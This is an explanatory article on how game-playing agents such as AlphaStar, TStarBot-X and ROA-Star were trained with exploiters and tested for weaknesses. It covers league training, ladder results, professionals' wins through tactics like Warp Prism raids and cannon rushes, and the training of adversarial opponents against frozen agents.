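| Relative population performance | Which of two groups does better when each plays its best mixture of agents | Strategies missing from both groups, and the weaknesses of individual agents |
| Win rate against held-out opponents | Whether the agent copes with strategies kept out of its training | Strategies the testers didn't think of |
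| Payoff of a trained best response | How badly a dedicated opponent can beat the agent | Weaknesses that the opponent's training doesn't find |
| Repeated play against people | Whether opponents who adapt can find a weakness and reuse it | Weaknesses the testers don't find, or can't exploit by hand |

Balduzzi and colleagues introduced relative population performance, the expected result when two groups of agents play each other and each chooses its mixture in equilibrium. Suppose group A contains a rush agent and an economy agent, and group B contains only a defence agent. Group A can send its economy agent, which beats defence, so it scores +1. If group B adds a rush agent, group A's best mixture is two-thirds rush and one-third economy, and its score falls to −1/3. A group can score higher by covering more strategies, but only strategies in the comparison count. Balduzzi and colleagues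 warn that an agent that looks worse than another may belong to a cycle that nobody has observed yet. Without the defence agent, for example, the rush agent would look better than the economy agent.

DeepMind trained its held-out opponents to follow 17 hand-picked strategies, such as early flying units. These opponents are a harder test than past versions of the agent, because those versions may all share the same gap.

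Mathieu and colleagues base their "robustness" score on an agent's worst result against a fixed set of reference agents. Of the six agents they trained for the benchmark, the one that did best against the very_hard built-in AI won 98% of those games but scored only 43% for robustness. Another won 95% and scored 50%. The final AlphaStar scored 100%, so no agent in the set did well against it, but the score doesn't measure how an agent does against opponents outside the set.

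*Reinforcement Learning*, a doctoral thesis by Ding (2026), compares four ways of testing agents from five training methods in the fighting game Street Fighter: the built-in AI, Elo ratings, trained exploiters and human players. The higher-rated agents were clearly better players, but they were almost as easy to exploit. Among the agents playing on the left side of the screen, the best one from league training, AlphaStar's method, had an Elo rating of 1,682, and the best one from fictitious self-play had 1,079. With that gap, the first should beat the second about 97% of the time. But when a separate new opponent was trained against each agent, it beat the first in 94% of games and the second in 100%. Across all five methods and both sides of the screen, these opponents won 88–100% of the time. People also beat the agents fairly consistently with simple tactics, such as defending and using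 well-timed low kicks.

### Why a trained opponent gives only a lower bound

In small games, researchers can calculate the best response exactly, as *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) does with linear programming. StarCraft II has too many possible games for this. But an agent with a fixed policy becomes part of the environment, as Ma, Dai and colleagues explain in *SUB-PLAY* (2024), so ordinary reinforcement learning can train an opponent against it.

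By definition, the best response to an agent earns at least as much against it as any other policy does. If a trained opponent averages 0.6 against the agent and the value of the game is zero, the agent's exploitability is at least 0.6. It could be higher, because training may have missed a better strategy. This lower bound holds only if researchers measure the opponent's payoff accurately. If they pick the highest-scoring of many opponents and don't retest it on new games, their estimate can be too high because the score may partly reflect luck.

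Timbers and colleagues show that an opponent trained to exploit an agent can miss its weaknesses. In a version of poker, their opponent won only 69% of the possible amount against an agent that always called, although that weakness is easy to calculate. In chess, their opponent could exploit an agent from early in its training but found no weakness in later versions. They think it never won a game against those versions and so had nothing to learn from. A failed search like this is weak evidence that an agent is safe, because the opponent faces the same exploration problem as any other learning agent.

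Dewey, Botyánszki and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Reasoning*, tested an agent at Liar's Poker, a bluffing game. In the smallest two-player version, it won 55% of hands against OpenAI's o3 language model and 48% against elite human players, but only 44% against an opponent trained to exploit it. The human result comes from just 100 hands, so it could easily be off by several points. Giving the trained opponent a larger network did not improve its results, which makes it less likely that network size was the limit. The researchers caution, however, that a better exploiter may exist.

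Even an exact measure of exploitability doesn't show how hard a weakness is to find. Timbers and colleagues compare a strong chess agent that loses to one clever line of play with an agent that always resigns. Both are maximally exploitable, although the first is the better player. They therefore suggest also measuring how much training an opponent needs before it starts to win.

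## How did AlphaStar search for its own weaknesses during training?

To find blind spots during training, AlphaStar's designers trained exploiters, agents meant to beat the ones that would eventually play people. They kept copies of the exploiters as practice opponents. DeepMind compared the exploiters to friends who help a StarCraft player practise by using strategies that expose the player's flaws, even if those strategies wouldn't beat everyone.

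Training had two stages. Each agent first learned to imitate human games, and then improved by reinforcement learning in a league of other agents.

### Imitating people

Vinyals and colleagues trained one network for each race on 971,000 replays from players rated above 3,500. Each network learned to imitate the human player's action in each situation. It received the statistic z, a summary of that player's strategy, but the researchers set z to zero in 10% of cases, so the network also learned to play without it.

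DeepMind then trained the networks further on 16,000 games won by players with a matchmaking rating (MMR) above 6,200. In games between Protoss players, this raised the win rate against the built-in Elite AI from 87% to 96%. Before any reinforcement learning, the resulting agents averaged 3,699 MMR on the human ladder, above 84% of players.

The main aim at this stage was variety. The imitation agents could build every unit in the game and played differently from one game to the next. Every agent in the league, including the exploiters, would start from these networks, so a strategy missing from them would be hard to discover later.

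### The network

AlphaStar's network has 139 million weights but uses only 55 million of them to play. The rest estimate who is winning, which is useful only in training. A transformer, the type of network behind language models, processes the list of units, relating each to the others. A second network processes the map, and "scatter connections" add each unit's information at its position on the map. An LSTM, a network with a memory, combines these outputs with what it has stored from earlier in the game. Further layers then choose the parts of the action one after another, with a pointer network picking the units. Vinyals and colleagues added some of these components one at a time to agents trained by imitation. The win rate against the Elite AI rose from 0% for the simplest network to 7% when the agent could choose the delays between its actions, 36% with the pointer network, 71% with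 the transformer and 87% with scatter connections.

### Learning from games between agents

AlphaStar's reinforcement learning used an actor–critic method, in which the actor is the policy and the critic estimates V(s), the result the agent can expect from its current situation. If a game goes better than the critic estimated after an action, training makes that action more likely, and if it goes worse, less likely. During training, the critic receives the opponent's observations as well as the agent's, which makes its estimates more reliable. In a test against fixed opponents, agents trained with this extra information won 82% of games, compared with 22% for agents trained without it.

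Thousands of matches run at once, so by the time the system learns from a game, it has already changed the policy that played it. A rule called V-trace corrects the policy updates for this by weighting each action by

ρ = min(π_new(a | s) / π_old(a | s), 1)

If the old policy chose an action with probability 0.4 and the new one would choose it with probability 0.1, the action counts for a quarter as much.

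Another rule, TD(λ), trains the critic. Its target for each situation combines the final result with the critic's own estimates for later situations. Vinyals and colleagues left the correction for older policies out of this rule. Many StarCraft actions have nearly the same effect, but the correction treats them as unrelated and so wastes much of the data. Leaving it out makes the critic's estimates slightly biased but less noisy.

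The third rule, UPGO (short for "upgoing policy update"), helps with credit assignment. Suppose an agent makes an excellent attack in the sixth minute and loses the game through a blunder in the ninth. If training used only the final result, it would discourage the attack. UPGO instead calculates the return as

Gₜ = rₜ + Gₜ₊₁ if the agent's next action is at least as good as the critic expected

Gₜ = rₜ + V(sₜ₊₁) otherwise

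The return follows the real game up to the blunder and then uses the critic's estimate of the position just before it, so the attack gets credit for the good position it created.

In a test against a fixed mixture of ten early exploiters, agents won 49% of games when trained with V-trace alone, 73% with TD(λ) added, and 82% with a third learning rule added as well. Exploiters learn by the same rules, so the rules also limit which weaknesses they can find in their training time.

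### Three kinds of agent

The league contains agents that are still learning and "players", which are copies of those agents saved earlier in training. A player's network never changes, so the league preserves old strategies.

| | Main agents | Main exploiters | League exploiters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number | 3, one per race | 3, one per race | 6, two per race |
| Opponents | Current main agents and all frozen players | Current main agents and their frozen copies | All frozen players |
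| When they add a frozen copy | Every 2 billion steps | After beating all three main agents in more than 70% of games, or after 4 billion steps | After beating every player in the league in more than 70% of games, or after 2 billion steps |
| When they restart from the imitation network | Never | Every time they add a copy | A quarter of the times they add a copy |

The system processed about 50,000 steps per second for each agent, so 2 billion steps took about 11 hours.

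Main agents were trained to beat every opponent, and they were the ones that later played on the ladder. In training, 35% of their games were self-play against the current main agents, 50% were against frozen players of every kind, and 15% were against past main exploiters and old main agents that they could no longer beat. If there were no such opponents, that 15% was also self-play.

Main exploiters look for weaknesses in the main agents and don't need to beat any other player in the league. An exploiter that has just restarted would lose almost every game against a main agent with weeks of training, and would learn little. So half of the time, and when its chance of winning is below 20%, it practises against frozen copies of the main agents, preferably ones near its own level.

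League exploiters look for strategies that no player in the league can beat. No main exploiter trains against them, so they can use strategies that would be easy to counter.

The restarts are meant to keep the exploiters varied. An exploiter that continued from its last success might keep refining the same trick, while one that starts again from human play may find a different one. But restarting also erases everything the exploiter has learned about fighting well. Han and colleagues calculate that, on average, AlphaStar's main exploiters restarted about once a day and its league exploiters about every two days.

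Suppose a main exploiter discovers that the Protoss main agent can't defend against Dark Templar, soldiers that most enemy units can't see. Once the exploiter also beats the other two main agents often enough, the league freezes a copy of it and resets the exploiter to the imitation network to search for another weakness. The Protoss agent now plays against the frozen copy in training, and its repeated losses push it to learn to build detectors.

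### Choosing the next opponent

In ordinary fictitious self-play, the main agent would play every frozen player equally often. Most of these games would be wasted, because it already beats many of the players nearly every time. DeepMind therefore used prioritized fictitious self-play. If x_B is agent A's probability of beating player B, A meets B with probability

P(B) = f(x_B) / Σ f(x_C)

where the sum runs over all candidates C. The usual weight is f(x) = (1 − x)ᵖ, which is largest for the opponents that beat A most often. A higher p concentrates more of the games on them.

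DI-engine's *starcraft player*, an open-source version of the league, uses a squared weighting (p = 2). If A wins 90%, 50% and 10% of its games against three players, their weights are 0.01, 0.25 and 0.81, which add up to 1.07. Dividing each weight by this total gives the second row of the table.

| Weight | Player A beats 90% of the time | Player A beats 50% of the time | Player A beats 10% of the time |
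|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| (1 − x)² | 1% | 23% | 76% |
| x(1 − x) | 21% | 58% | 21% |

The weighting in the last row favours evenly matched opponents. Main exploiters use it when they practise against frozen players, and so do struggling main agents, because an agent learns little from opponents that always beat it.

Prioritized sampling makes an agent train much more often against the few opponents that exploit its rare weaknesses. The agent in the earlier example wins 95% of its games against each of 99 opponents and 10% against one more. It would face that last opponent in 1% of its games with equal sampling, but in about 77% with the squared weight. Training then comes closer to improving the agent's worst result than its average, although that worst result is measured only against opponents already in the league.

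DeepMind ran the 12 learning agents for 44 days, each on 32 TPUs, Google's chips for neural networks. A single chip would have needed about 46 years to do the same work. By the end, training had produced almost 900 frozen players in the league.

### What each part contributed

DeepMind trained and compared simplified versions of the system to see which parts mattered. It first tested the effect of adding the two types of exploiter to a league of main agents, measuring the main agent's Elo rating and the whole league's relative population performance. Relative population performance is the expected result when two populations each play their best mixture of agents, so 50% means they are equal.

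| League | Elo rating of the main agent | Relative population performance |
|---|---|---|
| Main agents only | 1,540 | 6% |
| With main exploiters | 1,693 | 35% |
| With main and league exploiters | 1,824 | 62% |

Both types of exploiter improved both measures. The gain of 284 Elo points corresponds to winning about 67% of games by the paper's formula, or 76% by the approximation printed next to it. The formula uses e where the usual Elo formula has 10, so the same gap implies a lower win rate than it would in chess.

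The Elo test may favour leagues with exploiters. Its 57 test agents consisted of 17 that followed chosen human strategies and 40 early players from the full league, at least 20 of which were league exploiters. An agent trained with exploiters is probably better prepared for opponents like these.

The second comparison used only main agents and varied how they chose their opponents. The right-hand column gives the agent's win rate against whichever past version it did worst against, averaged over training.

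| Opponents | Elo rating | Lowest win rate against a past version |
|---|---|---|
| All past versions equally | 1,143 | 69% |
| Past versions, prioritized | 1,273 | 70% |
| Current version only (self-play) | 1,519 | 46% |
| Half self-play, half prioritized | 1,540 | 71% |

An agent trained only by self-play came within 21 points of the best rating, but it beat one of its own past versions less than half the time, a weakness its rating didn't reveal. Agents trained only against past versions forgot less but improved much more slowly. Splitting training evenly between the two methods gave the highest rating and the least forgetting.

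Human data had a larger effect than either choice. In DeepMind's tests of different ways to use it, the agent trained without human data scored only 149. Exploiters probably could not have made up for this, since they too must be able to build an army before they can find a weakness.

All these experiments used one map, Kairos Junction, and only Protoss-versus-Protoss games. They stopped after 10 billion steps, about a twentieth of a main agent's full training. DeepMind played 11,000 games to estimate each rating, so the ratings should be fairly precise, but the figure doesn't show how much the results would vary if someone repeated the training.

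The short training matters most for the exploiters. A main exploiter restarts after at most 4 billion steps, so one that never reached its target would have completed only two full attempts. The results are therefore good evidence that exploiters help early in training, but they don't show whether exploiters still find weaknesses after a month.

### The ladder test

Blizzard's *DeepMind Research on Ladder* invited players on the company's European servers to opt in to possible games against AlphaStar. Scientific American reports that the invitation went out in July and that most players accepted. The games counted towards players' ratings as usual, and AlphaStar did not learn from them. It played anonymously because DeepMind wanted opponents to use their "usual mix of strategies".

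DeepMind tested three stages of training in 360 games. For each race, the imitation agent played 30 games, the agent from day 27 played 60, and the final agent from day 44 played 30.

| Race | MMR after imitation | Final MMR | Final agent's wins in 30 games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protoss | 3,607 | 6,275 | 25 |
| Terran | 3,947 | 6,048 | 18 |
| Zerg | 3,544 | 5,835 | 18 |

All three final agents reached Grandmaster level, and DeepMind placed AlphaStar above 99.8% of the roughly 90,000 ranked players on the European server. The middle version was in the top 0.5%. Its anonymity was compromised after 50 games, so DeepMind stopped the test while its rating was still rising.

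DeepMind spread the final games over several accounts to make AlphaStar harder to recognize. It then calculated the final ratings itself, using Blizzard's model of how a rating difference affects the chance of winning. The same calculation gave TLO, the professional player on the team, a rating of 6,334 from his last 200 matches, compared with the 6,336 that Blizzard's system reported. The method therefore seems sound, though AlphaStar's ratings are less certain because it played only 30 games per race.

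Results for particular match-ups are much less certain. The Zerg agent won 5 of 6 games against Zerg players, which gave it an estimated rating of 6,500, but only 5 of 10 against Terran players, which gave it 5,531. The gap of almost 1,000 points might be due to a weakness against Terran or just a few unlucky games.

The test measured AlphaStar's strength against ordinary opponents well but, as Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge, it did not directly measure exploitation under repeated play.

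### Did the exploiters run out of weaknesses?

Vinyals and colleagues give two main reasons to think that the main agents became more robust during the 44 days. The main exploiters' performance declined, and the main agents beat a growing share of 17 held-out opponents that followed strategies such as early flying units. (One figure caption describes the second result the wrong way round, but the figure's axis and the main text agree on this reading.)

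The held-out opponents are the better evidence because the main agents never trained against them. But a main agent counted as beating an opponent if it won more than 80 of 160 games, so a 51% win rate was enough. The opponents also came from training without exploiters and followed plans that people had chosen, so nobody had trained them to attack the final agents' weaknesses. An agent that only became better at fighting would beat more of them even if its blind spots stayed the same.

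The decline in the main exploiters' wins may mean that fewer weaknesses were left, or that the exploiters had become too weak to find the ones that remained. The second explanation is plausible because a main exploiter that restarted on day 40 began from the same imitation network as one on day 1 and had the same 22 hours or so to train, but its target had trained for 40 days. It had to learn to survive against a much stronger player before it could exploit anything.

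The figure that shows the decline also rates every player against the whole league. An exploiter with one strategy that works only against the main agents could have a low rating and still expose a weakness in them, so its win rate against the current main agents would be more informative than its rating.

Huang and colleagues, who later trained ROA-Star, argue for the second explanation. They rebuilt AlphaStar's league for Protoss alone and trained it for 10 days. Their exploiters gradually lost the ability to beat the main agent. They suggest that once the main agent is strong, an exploiter with no particular strategy to try has too much to search. They tested this by giving exploiters specific human strategies to follow.

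Their rebuild doesn't prove that the same thing happened at DeepMind. It processed about 11,000 steps per second for each agent, compared with AlphaStar's 50,000. In ROA-Star's own league, main exploiters restarted after at most 400 million steps, a tenth of DeepMind's limit. If the rebuilt league used the same limit as ROA-Star's, its exploiters had far fewer steps to catch up than DeepMind's did.

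In Han and colleagues' smaller version of AlphaStar's league, exploiters with shorter training periods could hardly catch up with the main agent, and the problem grew worse as training went on. They responded partly by letting some exploiters continue from an earlier one that was still winning 20–50% of its games, instead of starting again from human play. But they note that AlphaStar's league exploiters kept improving throughout training despite their restarts. DeepMind's exploiters could evidently become strong within a few days, at least when they didn't have to restart every time.

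Other results from the league show that the main agents weren't just cycling through the same strategies. Of the roughly 3 million cycles that DeepMind found, only about 200 involved main agents alone, and newer main agents consistently beat older ones. The equilibrium mixture of all players, which DeepMind calculated at each point in training, consisted mostly of recent ones. These results are good evidence of progress against known strategies, but neither calculation could include strategies that the league hadn't discovered.

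A more direct test would be to freeze a final main agent and train a new opponent against it for much longer than exploiters usually train. The AlphaStar paper reports no such test. Ding ran a similar one in Street Fighter, where a new opponent beat even the best league agent nearly every time, although the results also suggest that league training can improve robustness. Skilled players could also test AlphaStar by studying it and playing it repeatedly. MaNa, who had lost to the earlier version, said in DeepMind's announcement of the final results that he could still spot some of AlphaStar's weaknesses.

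## How did people beat AlphaStar, and did later agents fix the weaknesses?

In December 2018, the professional player MaNa lost five games in a row to AlphaStar. Five weeks later he beat it with a simple trick, which he repeated until his army was large enough to win. Players on the ladder later found other weaknesses, and two research teams at the Chinese company Tencent tried to build leagues that would produce agents that were harder to exploit.

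### Ten wins and one loss

AlphaStar played its first professional opponent, TLO, on 12 December 2018 and won 5–0. TLO specializes in Zerg but had to play Protoss, because AlphaStar could only play Protoss against Protoss at the time. A week later, agents with more training also won 5–0 against MaNa, whom DeepMind ranked among the ten strongest Protoss players in the world.

DeepMind drew a different agent from the league's equilibrium mixture for each of the ten games. Some agents also had their own incentives, such as a reward for building more of a particular unit. A player who found a weakness in one agent's defence therefore couldn't count on finding it in the next. MaNa said the games had made him realize how much he relied on forcing mistakes and exploiting human reactions.

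DeepMind kept the results secret until 24 January 2019, when it announced them on a live stream. MaNa then played one more game, against a new agent that had to move a camera to see the map in detail.

This agent built a large army of Stalkers, which can shoot at both ground and air targets, and sent it towards MaNa's base. MaNa put a couple of units into a Warp Prism, a flying transport, and dropped them in the agent's base. According to The Escapist, these units could do some damage but were no serious threat, yet the agent turned its whole army around to deal with them. MaNa flew them away when the army arrived and brought them back when it set out again.

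The agent fell for this repeatedly, and its attack never arrived. MaNa used the time to build an army of Immortals, heavily armoured units that are strong against Stalkers. According to *AlphaStar AI goes 10-1 against human pros in demonstration*, he also scouted carefully, and the Immortals overpowered the Stalkers.

### Why didn't the agent stop the raids?

According to The Escapist, a human player might have left a few units at home, built fixed defences, built one or two aircraft to hunt the transport, or ignored the raids and attacked.

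AlphaStar's agents could build suitable aircraft. Korzekwa notes that in December they favoured armies of Stalkers and flying units that are strong against other aircraft, which fits the Phoenix, a fast Protoss fighter. It isn't clear why the January agent didn't build such aircraft when it needed them.

AlphaStar probably failed to adapt to repeated raids partly because its weights were fixed during the game. Its network had a memory, so it could in principle have reacted to the third raid differently from the first, but only in ways that training had already taught it. If few opponents in the league had raided like this, training gave it little incentive to learn a response. AlphaStar had also done well with massed Stalkers because it controlled them so precisely. MaNa thought its worst habit was its reluctance to move on from basic units.

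Korzekwa considers three explanations for the defeat: the camera, a shorter training time, and a flaw that the December agents also had but MaNa hadn't yet found. He suspects the first two mattered most, but finds the third hard to dismiss.

The camera may have made it harder for the agent to fight in two places, because it had to remember what was happening elsewhere instead of seeing it all at once. It seemed worse than its predecessors at handling events on opposite sides of the map, and less willing to split its army. But it evidently noticed the raids, since it responded to every one, so the camera doesn't explain why it kept choosing the same bad response.

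The agent had trained for only seven days, about as long as the agents that played TLO. Those agents had lost 94% of their training games against the ones that beat MaNa in December. But DeepMind estimated the new agent's rating at over 7,000, about the same as the agents that beat MaNa. It had trained against the existing league, so it may have learned faster than they had. If the estimate is right, the new agent wasn't much weaker on average, but an internal rating doesn't measure how well it would handle an attack that the league's agents didn't use.

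The agent clearly had a blind spot, since MaNa could make it repeat the same bad decision whenever he liked. The camera and the short training might explain why, but David Silver, one of AlphaStar's lead researchers, said after the game that it was hard to tell which difference was responsible. It is also uncertain whether the ten December agents shared the blind spot. Trying the same raids against them would have been a good test.

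### Weaknesses on the ladder

The 2019 ladder test gave many more people a chance to find AlphaStar's weaknesses. Some players worked out afterwards that they had faced it and posted their replays. One of them, the commentator Lowko, noticed that his opponent flew workers into his base to fight when the game was already lost.

Korzekwa reviewed some of these games before DeepMind published its results. The suspected AlphaStar accounts trapped themselves in their own bases with badly placed buildings, crowded their armies into dangerous bottlenecks to reach a single well-placed enemy, and stuck with strategies that weren't working. The players had probably identified AlphaStar correctly, because the accounts never used control groups, the keyboard shortcuts that practically every skilled player relies on. But DeepMind tested three versions of AlphaStar that summer, so the weaker ones may have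 made some of these mistakes.

DeepMind later released the replays of all AlphaStar's ladder games. Huang and colleagues, who built ROA-Star, found in these replays that AlphaStar rarely scouted effectively and responded slowly to what its opponent was doing. They report that Grandmaster players beat it easily with uncommon strategies such as the cannon rush. Their supplementary video shows AlphaStar losing to a cannon rush on the ladder, but they don't say how many games it lost this way or which version was playing. They were also presenting a rival method, though anyone can check their claim against the public replays.

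Han and colleagues, the TStarBot-X team, counted the units that AlphaStar's Zerg agent built in the same replays. In every game against another Zerg player, it used only Roaches, Zerglings, Ravagers and Queens. None of the four can fly, and only one, the Queen, can shoot at aircraft. This made the agent predictable, but the final version still won five of its six games against Zerg players, so a narrow strategy may do little harm until an opponent knows to expect it.

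### How a cannon rush works

In a cannon rush, a Protoss player attacks with buildings. The Photon Cannon is a defensive tower, and Protoss players can place it anywhere near a Pylon, a building that supplies power. The attacker builds a Forge at home, which unlocks the cannons. Meanwhile, one worker sneaks into the opponent's base and puts a Pylon in a corner where the opponent is unlikely to look. The worker then builds cannons around the Pylon. Each finished cannon protects the next one, and the attacker keeps building until the cannons can reach the opponent's workers and main buildings.

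The attack is easy to stop early. An unfinished cannon can't shoot, and a finished one stops working without power from a Pylon, so a defender who sees the worker arrive can chase it or take several workers off mining to destroy the Pylon. A defender who notices only when the first cannon fires has few soldiers and nowhere safe to gather minerals, which makes the attack very hard to stop. If the rush fails, the attacker is usually behind, because they spent minerals on the Forge and cannons instead of workers.

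An agent that rarely scouts is therefore a good target, however well it fights. It can lose before it has an army to control.

DeepMind reported that fast rushes with Photon Cannons were popular early in AlphaStar's first league, and that the agents abandoned them as training went on. The ladder version came from a later league, but something similar may have happened there. If so, the main agent would have practised mainly against early, clumsy cannon rushes, and prioritized matchmaking would have stopped choosing those opponents once it beat them reliably. That practice would not necessarily have prepared it for a Grandmaster's cannon rush. As far as the published accounts show, nobody has tested this explanation.

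### A league on a small budget

TStarBot-X (2020) trained for 57 days on 144 graphics processors. Han and colleagues, who built it, calculate that AlphaStar's league generated game data 73 times as fast as theirs and trained on data 30 times as fast. The comparison is rough because AlphaStar learned three races on four maps, while TStarBot-X learned only Zerg against Zerg on one map.

When a direct copy of AlphaStar's league kept settling on the same two early attacks, the team changed the exploiters. They trained six extra imitation networks, each on human games that featured a particular unit or strategy, such as flying Mutalisks or an attack with workers. Exploiters that started from these networks could already play a strategy when their training began. Others could build on an earlier exploiter that was still winning some of its games.

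AlphaStar's main agent was penalized for straying from a network that imitated human players. TStarBot-X's imitation network was much weaker than AlphaStar's, so staying close to it slowed the main agent's improvement. For the last 15 days of training, Han and colleagues also penalized the main agent for straying from its own version from about 12 hours earlier. This added penalty applied only to the first four minutes of each game. The main agent and the exploiters both improved much faster afterwards.

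On the last day, the main agent beat every earlier player in the league more than half the time, except for a few of the newest exploiters. The exploiters were still finding weaknesses after eight weeks, which is encouraging evidence about the method but also means that the main agent was still exploitable.

TStarBot-X won all 24 of its games against two Master-level players, but they were playing Zerg, which wasn't their usual race. Its games against two Grandmasters (7–0 and 4–1) are a better test. The Grandmaster who won a game said that the agent was "not good at multitasking and counter-multitasking", meaning that it had trouble attacking in several places at once or defending against such attacks. MaNa had exploited much the same weakness in AlphaStar. TStarBot-X had no camera to manage, so managing one is evidently not the only possible cause of this problem.

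Another agent, StarCraft Commander (SCC, 2021), played Terran. Its designers filtered the human replays, used a smaller network and trained additional main agents on chosen strategies. Han and colleagues report that it won some exhibition games against professionals, and Huang and colleagues describe its results as comparable to professional play, but neither group gives the scores. SCC had no limit on its actions per minute and acted much faster than people, so its wins are weaker evidence of good strategy.

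### Exploiters with a plan

Huang and colleagues designed ROA-Star (2023) after the exploiters in their rebuilt AlphaStar league stopped beating the main agent. To narrow the search, they gave most exploiters a human strategy to follow, from a set of 193 chosen for variety.

For each strategy, the league recorded how often the main agent won when it tried to follow that strategy and how far its actual build order strayed from the human's, measured by edit distance. Without the edit distance, a low win rate would be hard to interpret, because the strategy might be bad or the agent might have failed to carry it out.

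Whenever an exploiter restarted, the league gave it one of three roles:

| Role | Chance | Starts from | Strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploitative | 30% | The current main agent | One of the 10% with which the main agent wins most |
| Explorative | 50% | The imitation network | One of the 15% that the main agent follows least accurately |
| Unconditioned, as in AlphaStar | 20% | The imitation network | None |

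An exploitative exploiter starts as strong as its target, so it doesn't need days to catch up. It practises one successful strategy until its next restart, which lets it refine its control of individual units and find small mistakes in how the main agent fights. An explorative exploiter looks for larger strategic gaps by learning plans that the main agent has neglected. It gets the stricter build-order reward, so it can't earn credit while skipping important buildings.

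### Guessing what the fog hides

Huang and colleagues also wanted the agents to work out what their opponents were planning, so they trained a separate network on human replays to predict what a player couldn't see. From everything the player had seen of the opponent so far, the network estimated how many of each unit and building the opponent had, which technologies the opponent was researching, and whether important buildings stood outside the opponent's base. Replays contain the true answers, so the network could learn from its errors.

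The network has two parts. An encoder compresses the observations o into a short numerical summary h, and a decoder uses h to predict the hidden facts y. Training minimizes

L = −E[log p(y | h)] + β · KL(q(h | o) ‖ N(0, 1))

The first term is large when the decoder gives the true answer a low probability. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the encoder's distribution over summaries and a standard bell curve, which discourages the encoder from storing needless detail. β sets the balance between the two. The team adjusted the first term to give more weight to hard cases, because most technologies are absent most of the time.

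After this training, the team froze the encoder and gave its summary to every agent in the league as an extra input.

A prediction is only as good as the information behind it, so the agents also received a reward for scouting. It uses the cross-entropy between the true facts and the predicted probabilities:

H(t) = −Σ yᵢ · log Pᵢ(t)

Here yᵢ is 1 for each correct answer and 0 for the others, and Pᵢ(t) is the probability that the network assigns to answer i at time t. H is zero if the network is certain and right. Every 30 seconds, the agent receives

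r = max(H(t) − H(t_min), 0)

where t_min is the moment in the next 30 seconds when H is lowest.

Suppose the opponent has secretly built a Dark Shrine, and the network assigns this a probability of only 10%. This adds −log 0.1, or about 2.3, to H. If a scout then sees enough to raise the probability to 90%, the contribution falls to about 0.1 and the agent receives a reward of 2.2. Exploring an empty part of the map earns no reward unless it changes the prediction. The environment provides the true answer during training, but the agent doesn't need it when it plays.

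Huang and colleagues don't penalize the agent when H rises, because the opponent's army becomes harder to predict as a game goes on. Without that penalty, the reward isn't potential-based, so it isn't guaranteed to leave the best policy unchanged. An agent could in theory let its information go stale and earn the reward again by refreshing it. The paper doesn't report agents doing this, and good players also do some repeated scouting.

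### Which changes helped?

To separate the effects, Huang and colleagues trained five versions of the league for five days each, with the same computing power. They then ran 100 games between every pair of main agents saved during training. The table gives the final main agent's lowest win rate against any opponent.

| League | Lowest win rate |
|---|---|
| Rebuilt AlphaStar | 6% |
| With exploiters that follow random human strategies | 12% |
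| With the opponent model and scouting reward | 19% |
| With exploitative and explorative exploiters | 21% |
| ROA-Star, with all the changes | 50% |

Giving exploiters any human strategy helped, but choosing the strategies based on the main agent's record helped more. In a further test, explorative exploiters alone did better than random ones, and adding exploitative exploiters improved results again. The two main ideas seem to work best together, perhaps because unusual opponents give an agent more reason to scout. But all the opponents in this test were main agents, so it provides little evidence of how each version would do against a dedicated exploiter.

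The opponent model made the agent more flexible. Its win rate against Stalkers that can teleport short distances rose from 22% to 52%, and it rose by 6 to 10 percentage points against three other set strategies. Against Dark Templar, it built more Forges and more Photon Cannons, which can detect hidden units. In 2,000 games between agents with and without the new system, the scouting agent found its opponent's new buildings much sooner.

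The team then compared ROA-Star with the rebuilt AlphaStar after ten days of training. Each main agent played against every player from both leagues. ROA-Star won 84% of its games on average and 44% against its toughest opponent, compared with 70% and 1% for AlphaStar.

This is a striking difference, but the test somewhat favours ROA-Star. Its main agent had already trained against the exploiters from its own league, the more varied and dangerous group, while AlphaStar's main agent had not faced them before. Huang and colleagues also used their own version of AlphaStar, which trained at about a fifth of the speed of DeepMind's. The result shows that the new league was better at this level of computing power, but not that ROA-Star would have beaten DeepMind's final agent.

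### Twenty games against the same agent

Huang and colleagues trained the full ROA-Star for 50 days and tested it against professionals in Protoss-versus-Protoss games on one map. Its average speed stayed below 240 actions per minute and its peaks below 800, but the paper describes no camera restriction like AlphaStar's.

| Opponent | World ranking among Protoss players | ROA-Star's wins and losses |
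|---|---|---|
| herO | 2 | 3–2 |
| Jieshi | 19 | 10–10 |
| Cyan | 25 | 12–8 |
| MacSed | 39 | 10–10 |

ROA-Star played herO in two best-of-three matches, winning the first 2–0 and losing the second 2–1. The other three players each played 20 games, ten in one session and ten a week later. They could watch replays between games and plan what to try next, and the researchers encouraged them to look for weaknesses. Jieshi and MacSed chose to be paid three times as much for a win as for a loss, so they also had a financial reason to reuse anything that worked.

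Playing an agent repeatedly tests whether people can learn to beat it, which a short match can easily fail to show. Suppose a player wins 30% of games at first, but after six games discovers a trick that wins 90% of the rest. The player would probably lose a best-of-five match before finding the trick, but would win about 14 games out of 20. The December 2018 matches were even less likely to reveal such a trick, because players faced a different AlphaStar agent in each game.

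ROA-Star did better in this test than an agent with a simple weakness that players could reliably exploit would have. It varied its strategies, and no player found a way to beat it nearly every time. The team's video shows it scouting a professional's cannon rush and successfully defending against it, although one selected game doesn't establish how often it would succeed.

Huang and colleagues conclude that the agent is robust because none of its final win rates was below 50%. But they also report that it led against all three players early on and won less often as the players learned more about it, a decline the final win rates don't show. Jieshi and MacSed started behind and finished level, so each must have won most of the later games. For example, an agent that leads 7–3 after ten games and finishes at 10–10 has lost seven of the last ten.

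Twenty games are also too few for a precise estimate. Even if the players' chances had stayed the same throughout, a 10–10 result would be compatible with a true win rate of about 30% to 70%. Their chances evidently changed, so the later games are more informative. A longer series would have shown whether the professionals could keep improving against an agent that had stopped learning.

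## How is an opponent trained to exploit an agent, and in which games has it worked?

Three of the professionals who tested ROA-Star had 20 games each to look for its weaknesses, but a learning program can play a fixed agent millions of times and try things that no person would consider. Researchers have trained opponents this way in simulated sports, Go, a fighting game and several small games. The published attacks on StarCraft II agents mostly tamper with what the agent sees or controls, which is a different test from playing against it.

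### Freezing the victim

The attacker needs a victim that has stopped learning. In a two-player game, the next state depends on the current state s and on both players' actions, a for the adversary and b for the victim. We can write this as T(s, a, b). Once the victim is frozen, it always chooses b by the same rule, so the attacker can treat that rule as part of the game:

T′(s, a) = T(s, a, b), with b drawn from π_victim(b | s)

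Only the adversary is learning, so an ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm is enough to train it. It doesn't have to know the victim's policy, because it learns from the results of its games.

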